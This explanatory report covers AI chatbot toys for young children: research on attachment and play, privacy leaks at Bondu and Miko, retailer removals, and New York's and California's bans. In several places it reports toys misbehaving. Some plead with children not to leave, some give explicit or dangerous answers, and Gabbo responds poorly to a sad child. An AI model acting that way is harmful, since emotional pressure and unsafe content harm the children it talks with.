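The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes children hugging and kissing the chatbot toy Gabbo and saying they loved it. One child suggested playing hide-and-seek with it. Goodacre cautioned that this might simply be imagination. Small children also kiss ordinary teddy bears, so the affection is weak evidence that the chatbot caused an unusual attachment. A comparison with the same toy switched off would have been more informative.

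Gabbo's failures are easier to interpret. It sometimes ignored children's interruptions or mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, replied "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot" and suggested they keep the fun going. The five-year-old who said "I love you" and got a reminder about guidelines was also in this study.

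Goodacre worries that children who are just learning what friendship means may take their feelings to the toy instead of a grown-up, and that nobody will comfort them if the toy misunderstands. The recordings support part of this concern, since they show the toy responding badly to sadness. But they don't show that children who own such a toy confide less in their parents. Finding that out would take months of observation at home.

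The toy was also poor at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. Large language models are generally good at make-believe, so the cause may be the instructions that Curio gave this one. Another Curio toy told older children in an American study that it couldn't swim or draw. These answers have some value because they remind a child that the toy is a machine, but they also spoil the game. To keep both the reminder and the game, a designer would have to teach the toy to recognize when a child is pretending.

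Dezeen (2026) reported that the researchers repeatedly saw Gabbo block social and pretend play. A study of fourteen children can show that something happens, but it is far too small to establish how common it is or to rule out rarer reactions. If one child in twenty became distressed when the toy went away, a study of this size would have a nearly even chance of including no such child.

### Whether the toys help with language

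Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate. One parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a related paper on people who work with young children, also found some hope that the toys could help with language learning, along with fears about privacy and child protection.

*New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), an announcement from CHIA, a Cambridge AI center, lists support for language among the study's findings. But the university's fuller account describes this as some educators' opinion about what the toys might eventually do, and mentions no test of the children's vocabulary or speech before and after they used the toy.

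AI chatbot toys could still plausibly help young children develop language. They give a quiet child a reason to speak, answer the same question repeatedly, and use words the child may not hear at home. But learning to converse includes learning to take turns, and a toy that doesn't respond to interruptions gives children poor practice at this. Better speech recognition could make the toys beneficial overall.

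### Older children push back

In the American study, *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues watched eight children aged 6 to 11 use three Curio toys. The children played in small groups with adult researchers during two sessions in October 2025. The team analyzed the conversation logs in Curio's app and about 262 minutes of video.

At first, the children treated the toys as new acquaintances. They asked for names, birthdays and favorite numbers, and sometimes said "please". One girl asked Gabbo for its phone number "so it can talk to us whenever they want" and was disappointed that it had none. Such constant availability worries Common Sense Media.

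The children also tested the toys' limits. Two boys set harder and harder math problems until the toy failed, and one of them cheered. The other thought it was weird for a "stuffie" to know 12 times 12. When the toys didn't do what they wanted, children shook them, banged them on the head or announced, "You're arrested." Children of this age can evidently treat a toy as both somebody and a gadget within a few minutes, which makes the simple worry that they will just be fooled less convincing. But these children were with other people and were used to helping researchers criticize technology, so a lonely eight-year-old in her bedroom might behave differently.

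Children had trouble stopping the toys here too, but because of missed commands rather than emotional pressure. The toys responded to "go to sleep" but not to "go to bed". One boy complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Others could not get a toy to stop playing a song they disliked. A child who can't make a toy be quiet may end up playing longer than she wants, even if nobody designed it to keep her playing. Some of what looks like manipulation in a chatbot toy could therefore be bad engineering, although it is harder to explain an explicit plea to stay this way.

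In a larger study, *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) let 76 children aged 7 to 9 design their own chatbots over two weeks at five elementary schools. Each child brought a familiar toy, uploaded its picture and answered questions about its job, personality and rules. The child could then talk with the resulting character on a screen. Most children designed kind, helpful characters and gave them rules about how to treat people.

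When a character got something wrong, the children usually corrected it, persisted or tested it again. This suggests that children are willing to question a chatbot, at least in a lesson where that was part of the point and teachers could make the system insert factual errors for them to catch. Settings may be less useful as a safeguard, since few children went back to change them after a mistake. The study shows a way for children to learn from talking toys without a company choosing the friend for them, though the researchers did not follow the children's development.

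### The missing long-term evidence

No study described here measured how months or years with a chatbot toy affect a child. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four research databases for studies of generative AI toys for children aged 5 and under. Of the 346 results, seven were eligible, and these dealt with teaching children about AI, designing toys and the experience of using them. The review found "little to no evidence" on the toys' effects on education, development, mental health or privacy, so both the makers' claims about learning and the critics' fears remain unproven.

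Research on older robots hints that attachment may fade. *The robot that stayed* summarizes a nine-week trial of a humanoid robot in an elementary school. The robot excited the children at first, but they spontaneously played with it less often as the weeks passed, and by the eighth week they treated it as an ordinary member of the class. Toddlers who had a robot called QRIO in their playroom also lost interest over about two months, even though the researchers tried to keep its behavior fresh.

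Many children may likewise lose interest in chatbot toys within a few months. But those children shared a robot with a whole group, and the robots could not hold open-ended conversations as today's toys can. A toy that remembers one child's worries might keep her interest for longer. It might also matter most to the few children who never tire of it, and their experience would not show up in an average.

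According to Daily Voice, R.J. Cross of PIRG argues that nobody will know all the long-term effects until the first generation raised with AI companions grows up. She is right about effects on adult friendships, but researchers could answer some questions much sooner. They could randomly give some families a talking bear and others the same bear with its chatbot disabled, then compare the children's vocabulary, how much they play with others and whom they turn to when upset after six months. The doll trial shows that random assignment is workable for children's play. Legislators dropped the state study, which would have required New York's officials to look into several of these questions.

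According to Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), nearly half of parents have already bought an AI chatbot toy or considered buying one, and many hope the toys will help their children learn or behave well.

### What a toy can collect

Children are likely to share more with a friendlier toy. A five-year-old who tells a toy rabbit that his father has moved out thinks he is talking to the rabbit and doesn't realize, as a parent filling in an online form would, that he is giving information to a company.

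A written transcript of a child's speech is much easier to store and search than a recording. If a child has 50 exchanges a day with a toy, the company could hold more than 18,000 after a year. Together, they might include the child's school, bedtime, fears and relatives' names. Some toys can also collect images, and Miko 3 has optional facial recognition. Daily Voice reported that some Amazon listings advertised toys that could copy a relative's voice or track a child's emotional growth.

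Toy makers are usually not the only companies that receive children's data. Cross told Giella that conversations near a toy may also go to the company behind its AI model and possibly to others. In 2025, Curio's privacy policy named Kids Web Services, Azure Cognitive Services and OpenAI as companies that might collect children's data. Miko's policy was vaguer. It allowed sharing with game developers, business partners, service providers, affiliates and advertising partners, according to *AI toys are telling kids how to find knives*, which cites PIRG's report. Neither policy proves that data was shared, but parents can't tell from a term like "business partners" which companies might receive it.

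*Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, 2026) reports a warning that the apps parents install to manage these toys also track users and collect personal data. Parents may be able to see the conversations too, as Dangol's team could in Curio's app. This lets them check what the toy tells a four-year-old, but it is more delicate when an eleven-year-old thinks she has told a secret only to her toy. Common Sense Media also warns that the apps' "parental insights" into a child's development are frequently inaccurate, so a family may give up some of the child's privacy for a poor assessment.

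### Toys that listen and take pictures

In its 2026 tests, PIRG found that the Curio rocket and the Ropet Kamomo listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. A toy has to process some sound to detect a child's speech, so constant listening does not necessarily mean that it records everything or sends it to a server. Families cannot easily tell whether it does. The toy may also pick up grandparents and visiting friends who have not been asked for their consent.

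The Ropet toy also unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even with Minor Mode on, a setting that Ropet claims prevents new photos. This is arguably PIRG's most troubling privacy finding, because a careful parent would have turned the setting on and trusted it. Daily Voice does not report whether the photos left the toy. Photos kept in the toy's memory would be a smaller problem than photos on a company's server, but the setting failed either way.

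### The Bondu and Miko exposures

Bondu, which makes AI stuffed animals, exposed more than 50,000 chat logs through a web console that security researchers found anyone with a Gmail account could log in to. The logs contained transcripts of children's conversations, along with names, birth dates, family details and preferences, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*.

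Bondu quickly shut the console after the researchers notified it, and said it had found no evidence of misuse by anyone else. But a company that let any Gmail user in may not have kept records good enough to show earlier access. A stranger with these logs could have approached a child knowing her birthday, her brother's name and her favorite dinosaur.

Staff of US Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal recorded the network traffic between a Miko 3 robot and the company's servers. They found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's audio replies, according to a letter from Blackburn's office. The senators put the number of replies at "thousands – if not tens of thousands". Miko had left the dataset unsecured. *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Blumenthal's office, reported that the company took the dataset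 down after receiving the letter.

The Miko files contained the robot's half of the conversations, so they were probably less revealing than Bondu's transcripts. But the replies often included names and details of what the children had discussed. A hypothetical reply such as "I'm sorry your dog died, Emma" reveals nearly as much as the child's own words.

In both cases, a company with products for small children failed at basic security, and outsiders noticed before the company did. Neither case shows that a criminal used the information. More exposures may have gone unnoticed, because a toy that leaks data still works normally and parents have no reason to complain.

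### Harms a sales ban can prevent

A ban on sales works best against attachment and displacement because it keeps new companion toys away from children before they bond with them. It also doesn't require anyone to decide how much attachment is too much. How much a child benefits depends on what replaces the toy. She may gain something if she gets blocks or a silent doll, but may gain nothing if she talks to a chatbot on her mother's tablet instead.

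Better design could remove some of the pressure to keep playing. A toy could accept any ordinary way of saying stop, say a plain goodbye and let parents set a time limit. None of the toys in PIRG's 2025 report let parents limit how long a child plays or require breaks, according to SAN's *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season*. Miko 3's goodbyes were milder in 2026, which suggests that such changes are possible.

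The failures that the Cambridge researchers saw are harder to fix. A toy that understood "I'm sad" and happily opened an imaginary present would be a better playmate, but a child might then confide in it more and look for her mother less. The researchers recommend limiting how far toys encourage children to befriend them or confide in them. They also recommend that makers test toys with children before release and that families keep them in shared rooms. These measures would probably help, but a company that sells toys as friends would be reluctant to adopt the first one voluntarily. The case for a ban is strongest here, though it rests on a plausible mechanism rather than measured harm.

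The privacy risks, by contrast, have well-known remedies that don't depend on settling how a toy affects a child's mind. A button that the child holds down while speaking prevents constant listening, and parents can check a physical camera cover, unlike Minor Mode. Proper access controls would have prevented both exposures. Requiring companies to delete conversations after 30 days would limit the damage when security fails. At 50 exchanges a day, a leak would reveal about 1,500 of a child's exchanges instead of about 18,000 from a full year.

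New York's ban gives children some privacy protection indirectly, by keeping toys that could record them off the market. But Article 48 has no rules on data. A maker that redesigned a toy to escape the ban could stop using old conversations to personalize new ones and still keep all of them on its servers. The ban also does nothing about recordings from toys that families already own. Only data rules, such as the federal children's privacy law, or a company's decision to delete the files would help those children.

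## Reactions from advocates, toy makers, retailers and critics

R.J. Cross of PIRG welcomed New York's ban partly because it is temporary. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) quoted her as saying a pause gives AI companies, toy makers, retailers and regulators time to work out what role AI should play in children's lives, "if any". She thought there "could be room for toys that are really educational tools", but said today's AI toys are general-purpose chatbots designed to be a child's friend.

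Jo Frost, the parenting expert known as Supernanny and chief advisor to the British nonprofit Alliance 4 Children, told Giella that children "must never be the testing ground" for technology that puts their well-being at risk. She hoped other states would follow New York. By 3 December, consumer advocates were asking for the same thing. Common Dreams quoted one of their arguments that day: "We cannot rely on corporations to make decisions on the safety of products".

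The Toy Association came out against the ban on the day Hochul signed it.

### Positions from before the signing

Some well-known statements on the subject predate the law or concern a different bill. In June, James Steyer of Common Sense Media praised a separate New York bill on chatbot features for minors as "a huge victory for kids and families", according to City & State. For ages 6 to 12, his organization's advice on the toys is milder than the ban, because it urges caution but does not tell parents to avoid them.

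Fairplay opposed the toys before New York had a bill. More than 150 experts and groups endorsed its November 2025 advisory, according to OPB. They included Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who writes about people's relationships with machines, and the pediatrician Jenny Radesky. Their support shows that the worry is common among people who study children, but it adds little to the evidence about the toys, because nobody has yet done the long-term studies these experts would need.

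The Business Council of New York State objected to the other chatbot bill, saying it defined chatbots too broadly and would in effect keep minors from essential online tools, Bloomberg Government reported. This objection would be much weaker against the toy ban, because its definition of an AI companion excludes many talking toys.

### The letter to Amazon and eBay

On 23 November, the day before Hochul signed the ban, a coalition of more than 155 groups and experts asked the heads of Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys immediately. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026) lists some of the signatories, including Radesky, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, the early-childhood organization Zero to Three and The Anxious Generation Movement, which the author Jonathan Haidt founded.

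The coalition had found nearly 30 AI toys on Amazon's UK site in late October, in addition to the more than 50 on its US site. Little-known outside vendors sold most of the toys. Parents who want a refund or an explanation of what a toy records may have trouble finding anyone to ask.

The coalition made four demands, and by 4 December both companies had gone some way toward meeting them:

| Demand | Amazon | eBay |
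|---|---|---|
| Suspend toys with generative AI chatbots that sellers market to under-16s or that under-16s are likely to use | Removed most AI toys for children in the US and Canada | Banned children's toys that connect to a companion chatbot, worldwide |
| Keep them off sale until independent tests show that they are safe | Requires brands to get its approval first | Announced a ban without mentioning tests |
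| Stop listings that present chatbots to children as friends, and correct contradictory age labels | No separate answer | No separate answer |
| Warn earlier buyers and offer refunds | No offer in its statement | No offer in its statement |

The coalition asked for more than New York's law requires. It wanted a higher age limit and a stop to sales of any children's toy with a generative chatbot, including toys that keep no record of conversations. Unlike the law, it also set a condition for allowing the toys back on sale: "These products should be shown to be safe before they reach children".

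That condition could be very hard to meet, because the coalition wanted the tests to cover psychological and developmental harm. Researchers can't learn how a year with a chatbot toy affects four-year-olds unless some four-year-olds have one. Medicine handles the same problem with small, closely supervised trials that require consent, and that approach would probably work here too. But a company would have to pay for the trials, and one that sells $29 toy rabbits is unlikely to be willing to do so.

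### How the companies responded

Amazon told the Guardian that it had removed the named products while it reviewed the coalition's claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). Alliance 4 Children said that Amazon had already taken down a listing for one of the toys at issue, the plush bunny that connected to ChatGPT, and that a different seller was offering it 48 hours later. Amazon then removed the second listing.

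On 2 December Tangermann reported that Amazon was removing most of its AI chatbot toys. According to a Fairplay list published by Giella, the affected brands were Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol. Amazon said that brands selling such toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements".

Checking brands in advance should work better than waiting for complaints, because a new seller can't just relist the bunny. But Fairplay noted that Amazon still sold AI companions for adults, so a vendor might try to pass off a toy panda as one. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that a few AI toys had already "slipped through the cracks", and she wanted Amazon to watch for loopholes.

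PIRG had faulted the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny for explicit and dangerous answers but praised the guardrails of Miko and Curio. Amazon removed all four brands. Miko's safety work will have helped it return if Amazon's approval process readmits Miko and keeps Alilo out, but not if the process rejects every brand.

eBay announced a broader ban on 4 December. It covers toys "designed or advertised for children" that connect to a companion AI chatbot, according to a spokesperson quoted in Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*. The word "advertised" should help eBay deal with a robot whose label says 14 and up but whose pictures show small children. eBay can also act against private sellers of used toys, whom New York's attorney general may be unable to penalize. It only has to take down the listing.

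Verghese (2026) reported in *Breaking News* that Franz was "thrilled". Franz asked Amazon to extend its removals worldwide, to explain how it will approve AI toys and to let experts help write the rules.

She credited the coalition's letter, which is plausible because Amazon changed course nine days after receiving it and eBay two days after that. But PIRG and NBC News had published tests with damaging results the week before the letter, and New York's ban became law the day after it. A coming ban in California would also have required Amazon to stop selling the toys there within weeks, and KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) mentions that ban alongside the removals. Still, Amazon also acted in Canada and eBay acted worldwide, which no state law required, so bad publicity probably mattered more than the legal deadlines.

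### What other retailers removed

News reports disagree about what Walmart and Macy's stopped selling. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that they and Amazon had pulled the products that PIRG flagged. *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026) reported that the three had stopped selling new AI-powered toys for children, such as the panda and the bunny.

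The narrower account is safer. Fairplay's list supports it for Amazon, since it includes both GoLabs and Alilo. Walmart, Macy's and Target had also agreed to pull a third toy, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw. Tangermann reported that this plush cat had described historical atrocities to NBC News in graphic detail. Amazon had sold NBC the cat and was still offering it on 17 November. Pulling three toys after bad publicity does not necessarily commit a retailer to refusing others, and Franz had complained in the letter's announcement that retailers act only "when they are called out".

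The retailers' decisions affect New York families sooner than the law does. Chatbot toys became much harder to buy on Amazon and eBay in the first week of December, during a holiday season that ends before the ban takes effect. Makers can still sell to New Yorkers from their own websites until 22 February. Either marketplace could reverse its policy next year, while the ban binds sellers until 2032.

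### The toy industry

The Toy Association told toy companies about the moratorium in the first lines of its 24 November notice, which Targeted News Service carried. According to The Dispute Index's summary of the notice, the association also said it opposes moratoriums, supports a "study approach" and is developing safety guidelines for AI toys.

The Toy Association has some reason to feel badly treated. In March, it told members in *AI in Toys* (2026) that the New York bill would ban chatbot toys and set up a study committee. Legislators then kept the ban, which the association opposes, but dropped the study it says it wants.

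Gounardes wanted experts to study the toys while they were off the market, but the association presumably wants the research to happen while companies keep selling them. Continued sales would produce better data, because researchers could observe ordinary families using the toys, but would also leave children exposed to any harm the researchers eventually found.

The association was already working on the guidelines with member companies and outside lawyers in March, and described them as "rigorous" and "voluntary". It was still developing them eight months later.

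The Toy Association's older *Statement on Internet Connected Toys* points to an existing technical standard for connected products. It also praises the Federal Trade Commission's approach to voice recordings, under which a company promptly deletes a recording once the toy has recognized the child's request. That rule is sensible for toys that obey commands, but it protects children's privacy less when a toy holds conversations, because the company could delete the recording and keep the transcript.

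A bigger weakness of voluntary guidelines is that they bind only the companies that adopt them. Careful brands would follow the guidelines and could advertise that they do, but the brands that most need rules could ignore them. The little-known vendors behind most of Amazon's AI toys have little reason to adopt them.

The Toy Association seems to have worked harder on other bills than on New York's toy bills. In June, its *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) described continuing work with an industry coalition on two California bills about companion chatbots in every kind of product. The update told members only that New York's toy bills were awaiting votes. The broader bills may simply affect more of the association's members, since the big traditional toy companies don't yet sell chatbot toys.

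Makers of chatbot toys seem to have said less about the law than their association has. Hughes's report on the signing quotes none of them. When Miko defended its robot to Giella in December, it cited the robot's guardrails and results in PIRG's tests. A small company may see little benefit in arguing with a governor about children's safety when it could redesign its toy or stop shipping to New York.

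Sherrie Rollins Westin, who runs Sesame Workshop, told Fortune shortly before the signing that the company would "absolutely not" make human-like AI toys of its characters. She feared that an AI-powered Elmo would compete with the bond between a child and an adult. Her concern is close to the case for New York's law, and she voiced it even though such a toy could have made a good deal of money.

### Ban or safety standard

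The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made the fullest case against a ban in March, when it commented on California's similar bill. Its *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) mainly objects that the bill would treat a toy with content filters and parental controls exactly like one with no safeguards. Manufacturers would then gain nothing by making their toys safer, since even the safest one would be illegal to sell.

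This objection applies to New York's law too. A supporter can answer that toy makers still have customers elsewhere, since New York and California together have only about a sixth of the US population. That answer is weaker than it was in March because Amazon and eBay are now also closed to most of these toys, leaving far fewer places where a maker can profit from being careful.

Reason would rather regulate chatbots the way the state regulates other dangers in toys, by identifying each hazard, setting a standard and holding manufacturers to it. This has worked well for small parts and lead paint. A standard for chatbots would be harder to write, and under Reason's approach the toys would stay on sale until one existed.

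It replies that legislators should write the standard now, with the manufacturers' help, instead of freezing the market for four years. Otherwise, legislators will be "no closer to a framework" when the ban ends, and the industry may have lost its investors. New York legislators made this criticism easier when they dropped the study.

A conditional ban would avoid much of this dispute. The state could keep each model of companion toy off sale until it passes an approved test. Children would not have the toys at home while evidence was still being gathered, and makers would have a standard to meet. The coalition's second demand to Amazon and eBay takes this form. A conditional ban would work only if someone wrote a test that a good toy could pass, because otherwise it would amount to a permanent ban.

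Reason also argued that foreign companies would keep building the toys while Californian companies could not. This is partly true of New York, where a local factory may not make companion toys even for export. The ban on sales, however, applies to foreign companies too. It will be harder to enforce against a distant seller who mails single parcels than against a company in Brooklyn, so local businesses that obey the law may well end up worse off.

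### Lost benefits and unproven benefits

Reason warned that California's bill could apply to tutoring tools and interactive lessons, because at the time it covered products meant for play by anyone under 18. This criticism applies less to New York's law, which has a lower age limit and defines an AI companion narrowly.

Cross and Reason reach different conclusions, but both accept that a good educational AI toy is possible. Cross says the market does not offer one yet, while Reason raises the concern that a ban will stop anyone from building one. A toy maker can test who is right by selling a toy in New York that teaches without posing as a friend, which the law probably allows.

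The two sides also start from different assumptions when nobody knows whether the toys help. Reason wrote of "potentially beneficial technologies", while Franz said in the letter's announcement that nobody had proven any AI toy "safe and beneficial for children". Both statements are accurate, since researchers have found little evidence either way.

Uncertainty alone can't settle whether to ban chatbot toys, because most toys are sold without proof that they are good for children. But testers have already found several chatbot toys giving dangerous answers. Any harm to children's relationships would also be slow to appear and hard to undo, while a child who waits a few years for a talking bear loses little. This seems a good reason for caution with the youngest children, but a weaker one for an eleven-year-old who would enjoy arguing with a robot and is unlikely to mistake it for a person.

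### Parents' choice

A parent might reasonably object that the decision should be hers. She knows whether her son is lonely or just curious, and she can take the toy away if it upsets him. The state lets her give him a tablet, which can lead him to far worse things than a chatbot toy would say.

A parent in a shop can squeeze a doll to see whether its eyes come off, but she can't check what a chatbot will say forty minutes into a conversation. The coalition added that a company can change the AI inside a toy remotely at any time, so a toy that a parent tested thoroughly in December might behave differently by March. FoloToy fixed the Kumma bear's weak guardrails, but PIRG complained that the company had become less open about which model runs the toy.

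That reply supports disclosure at least as well as it supports a ban. The state could require makers to name the model, publish test results and tell parents before a major change. Parents who read all this would make a more informed choice. Most would probably not read it, though, and those who did would still have to guess how the toy might affect their child's friendships, which the makers don't know either.

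### Too late, too narrow or too short

New York's ban starts about eleven weeks after Amazon and eBay acted. Although eBay can change its own rules immediately, a law that can cost a company $15,000 a day should give businesses some time to clear their stock.

People who share the coalition's aims also have grounds to call the law too narrow in its age limit and its definition of an AI companion. The law's supporters would disagree about whether five years is too short. Franz said on 4 December that "There is no place for AI toys in children's lives", so she has little reason to want the ban to end in 2032. Cross likes that the ban is temporary.

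### Where the parties agree

Nobody in this debate has argued that the toys PIRG tested are all fine as they are. Reason wrote that it shared the California sponsor's goal of protecting minors from harmful chatbots, and the Toy Association is writing guidelines, which suggests it sees a need for them. PIRG has asked companies to stop designing toys as children's friends, to be more open about safety measures and to give parents more control. It also wants OpenAI and Mattel to publish more about their partnership before any product comes out. These requests suggest that PIRG wants better AI toys rather than none at all.

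The parties could probably agree on much of a basic standard, including a limit on what toys may discuss, working parental controls and prompt deletion of recordings. PIRG's first request would be the hardest for makers to accept, because many of them sell their toys as friends.

Amazon may settle some of these questions before any legislature does. It already uses "additional safety and privacy requirements" to decide which AI toys to sell, and makers that want to reach American families have a strong reason to meet them. If Amazon published the requirements, parents and PIRG could judge whether they are strict enough, and legislators could use them as a draft to improve on.

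## California's moratorium and other rules for AI toys

California's ban on toys with AI chatbots starts on 1 January 2027, about seven weeks before New York's, and expires on 1 January 2031. It covers a wider range of products than New York's. The Senate passed the ban, Senate Bill 867, by 39–0 and the Assembly by 74–1, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, the day after the legislature sent it to him, and it became Chapter 189 of the state's 2026 statutes.

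### From 12 to under 18 to under 16

Senator Steve Padilla's first draft, in the California State Senate's *Companion Chat Bots in Toys* (2025), had no enforcement clause and covered toys for children aged 12 or younger, the limit New York later chose. On 23 February, Padilla extended the ban to toys for children under 18 and moved it into California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which already let injured people sue.

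The age limit dropped to under 16 on 27 August, four days before the final votes. The change came late enough to confuse Padilla's own staff, and his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* gives the limit as under 16 in two places and under 18 in a third.

Padilla's argument for the bill may explain why he extended it past age 12. It cites Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). The ban would not have covered that chatbot, which was not in a toy, but a ban that stopped at 12 would have left out children Setzer's age.

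On 13 August the Assembly also rewrote the definition of a toy to cover any physical product that a company designs, makes or markets as a plaything for children under 16. The earlier wording, like New York's, depended on what the manufacturer designed or intended. Advertising a robot to children now seems to be enough by itself to make it a toy under California's definition, while in New York it is evidence of what the maker intended.

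### What California means by a companion chatbot

The bill's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like traits and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

A toy can meet this test more easily than New York's. The test depends on what the chatbot can do, so a maker can't avoid it by arguing that it never designed the toy to be a friend. It also includes nothing about emotional questions.

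The words "including by" make it unclear whether a toy that forgets every conversation is legal. If they introduce requirements, the toy is probably legal, because it can't sustain a relationship. If they only introduce examples, it might still be illegal, because it could meet a lonely child's social needs for an afternoon. One of the law's exclusions slightly favors the second reading. It exempts stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. A device that can't sustain a relationship would hardly need an exemption if every companion chatbot had to sustain one, because it would already fall outside the definition.

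The law also excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. It has no exclusion for education. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California told legislators that the bill doesn't prohibit educational technologies. That is right for a device that drills spelling, but doubtful for a plush spelling tutor that also acts as a friend.

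### The two bans side by side

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Toys covered | For children under 16 | For children aged 12 or younger |
| Chatbots covered | Human-like and capable of meeting social needs | Designed to simulate a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue |
| Forbidden acts | Making, selling, exchanging, holding for sale or exchange, offering to retailers | Making, selling, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing |
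| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general, against operators |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 per day for each violation |
| Dates | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | 22 February 2027 to February 2032 |

A company might design a desktop robot for 14-year-olds and advertise it only to them. The robot remembers its owner's friends, asks how she is feeling and talks about her problems at school. The company could sell it in New York, because the federal definition of a children's toy stops at age 12, but California's ban would cover it until 2031. The company could sell the robot in both states if it redesigned and marketed it for people aged 16 and over.

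The laws can also differ on a toy for small children. Suppose a plush rabbit for six-year-olds remembers the child, calls her its best friend and chats about her day, but never asks about her feelings unless she brings them up. It lacks one of the three features in New York's definition, so it is probably legal there. California's definition clearly covers it. A company that wants to sell one product nationwide will therefore have to design for California's rule first.

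A smaller difference is that New York also bans distributing the toys, which may cover a charity that gives away robots or a university that lends them to families for a study. California's list of banned acts doesn't include distribution, and giving something away is neither a sale nor an exchange. Research on how chatbot toys affect children is lacking, and it may be easier to do in California if researchers can get the toys without buying them there.

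### Who can sue in California

A person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can ask for an injunction, damages and legal fees, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 867* (2026). A parent who paid $99 for a banned toy bear could argue that she was injured because she spent money on something the shop could not legally sell, but she would have a much weaker claim if she had only seen it on the shelf.

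Few families would go to court alone for $1,000, so it matters that they could recover legal fees and combine their claims. If a company illegally sold 300 bears and every buyer won, it would owe at least $300,000 plus fees. That is less than even the lowest of the maximum penalties for 300 sales in the Buffalo example. But California's $1,000 per violation is a minimum and would go to the buyers, while New York's figures are maximums.

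Shops face more legal risk in California. The ban applies to any "person", and the clause allowing lawsuits doesn't limit defendants to operators. The California Retailers Association asked legislators to make shops liable only if they knew a product broke the law. The final text contains no such condition, so a shop that sells a boxed robot without knowing what is inside could still lose a lawsuit.

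California's toy ban doesn't expressly give the attorney general power to sue. The state's Department of Justice nevertheless told legislators that it expected to investigate and prosecute violations, at a cost of up to $850,000 a year. It wanted a lawyer, an investigator, an information technology specialist and a legal secretary for the work, according to CalMatters. The department planned to draw on the state's Unfair Competition Law fund, which suggests that it would sue under that law. The law lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 for each illegal business act, so California could use it to enforce the ban, much as New York might be able to use section 63(12). The department said it couldn't absorb the cost, so the work depends on legislators funding it.

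### New York's 2025 duties for AI companions

Since November 2025, Article 47 of New York's General Business Law has required operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user talks about suicide or self-harm, and to refer that user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Operators must also remind users that they are not communicating with a human. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the law. When the law took effect, Attorney General James said she wouldn't hesitate to hold companies accountable for "unsafe AI products" (WSHU, 2025).

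Legislators wrote these duties for people who can read a screen and make a phone call. If a five-year-old tells a toy panda that she wants to hurt herself, the toy must mention a crisis service, but Article 47 does not require the company to alert her parents, which would help her far more. The duty also depends on the toy recognizing speech correctly, and Curio's Gabbo misheard a three-year-old who said "I'm sad".

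The reminders would be of limited use too. A child who plays for forty minutes a day would hear only one a day, at the start. A spoken "I'm not a person" may help an eight-year-old, but it is less clear what it would mean to a three-year-old who thinks of her bear as a friend and has never thought it was a person.

Article 47 has no rule on sexual talk or other dangerous advice. It defines an AI companion the same way the toy ban does, so a maker that escapes the ban by removing a toy's memory also escapes the duties in Article 47.

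### The October law would change the toys more

The law that Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 goes much further in restricting what a toy may say. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, identifies it as Senate bill 9051-B. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and forbids operators to provide minors with twelve features it lists as "unsafe".

In practice, an operator has to leave the features out unless it has used a permitted method to check that the user is an adult. A user's own claim to be over 18 isn't enough. A toy maker has no reason to check ages, since its customers are children, so it would have to build a chatbot without the twelve features.

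The table shows how the two chatbot laws would apply to things that toys said or did in tests, or that their makers might want them to do, assuming the toy meets the definition in each law.

| Behavior | 2025 law | October 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a child "I'm your friend" | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Pleads with her not to leave | Allowed | Forbidden as an emotional appeal |
| Asks, unprompted, whether she is lonely | Allowed | Forbidden |
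| Brings up yesterday's worry | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Encourages her to keep a secret about their talks | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Describes bondage | Allowed | Probably forbidden as sexually explicit |
| Explains how to light a match | Allowed | Not on the list |
| Hears her talk about self-harm | Must refer her to a crisis service | Must not encourage it |

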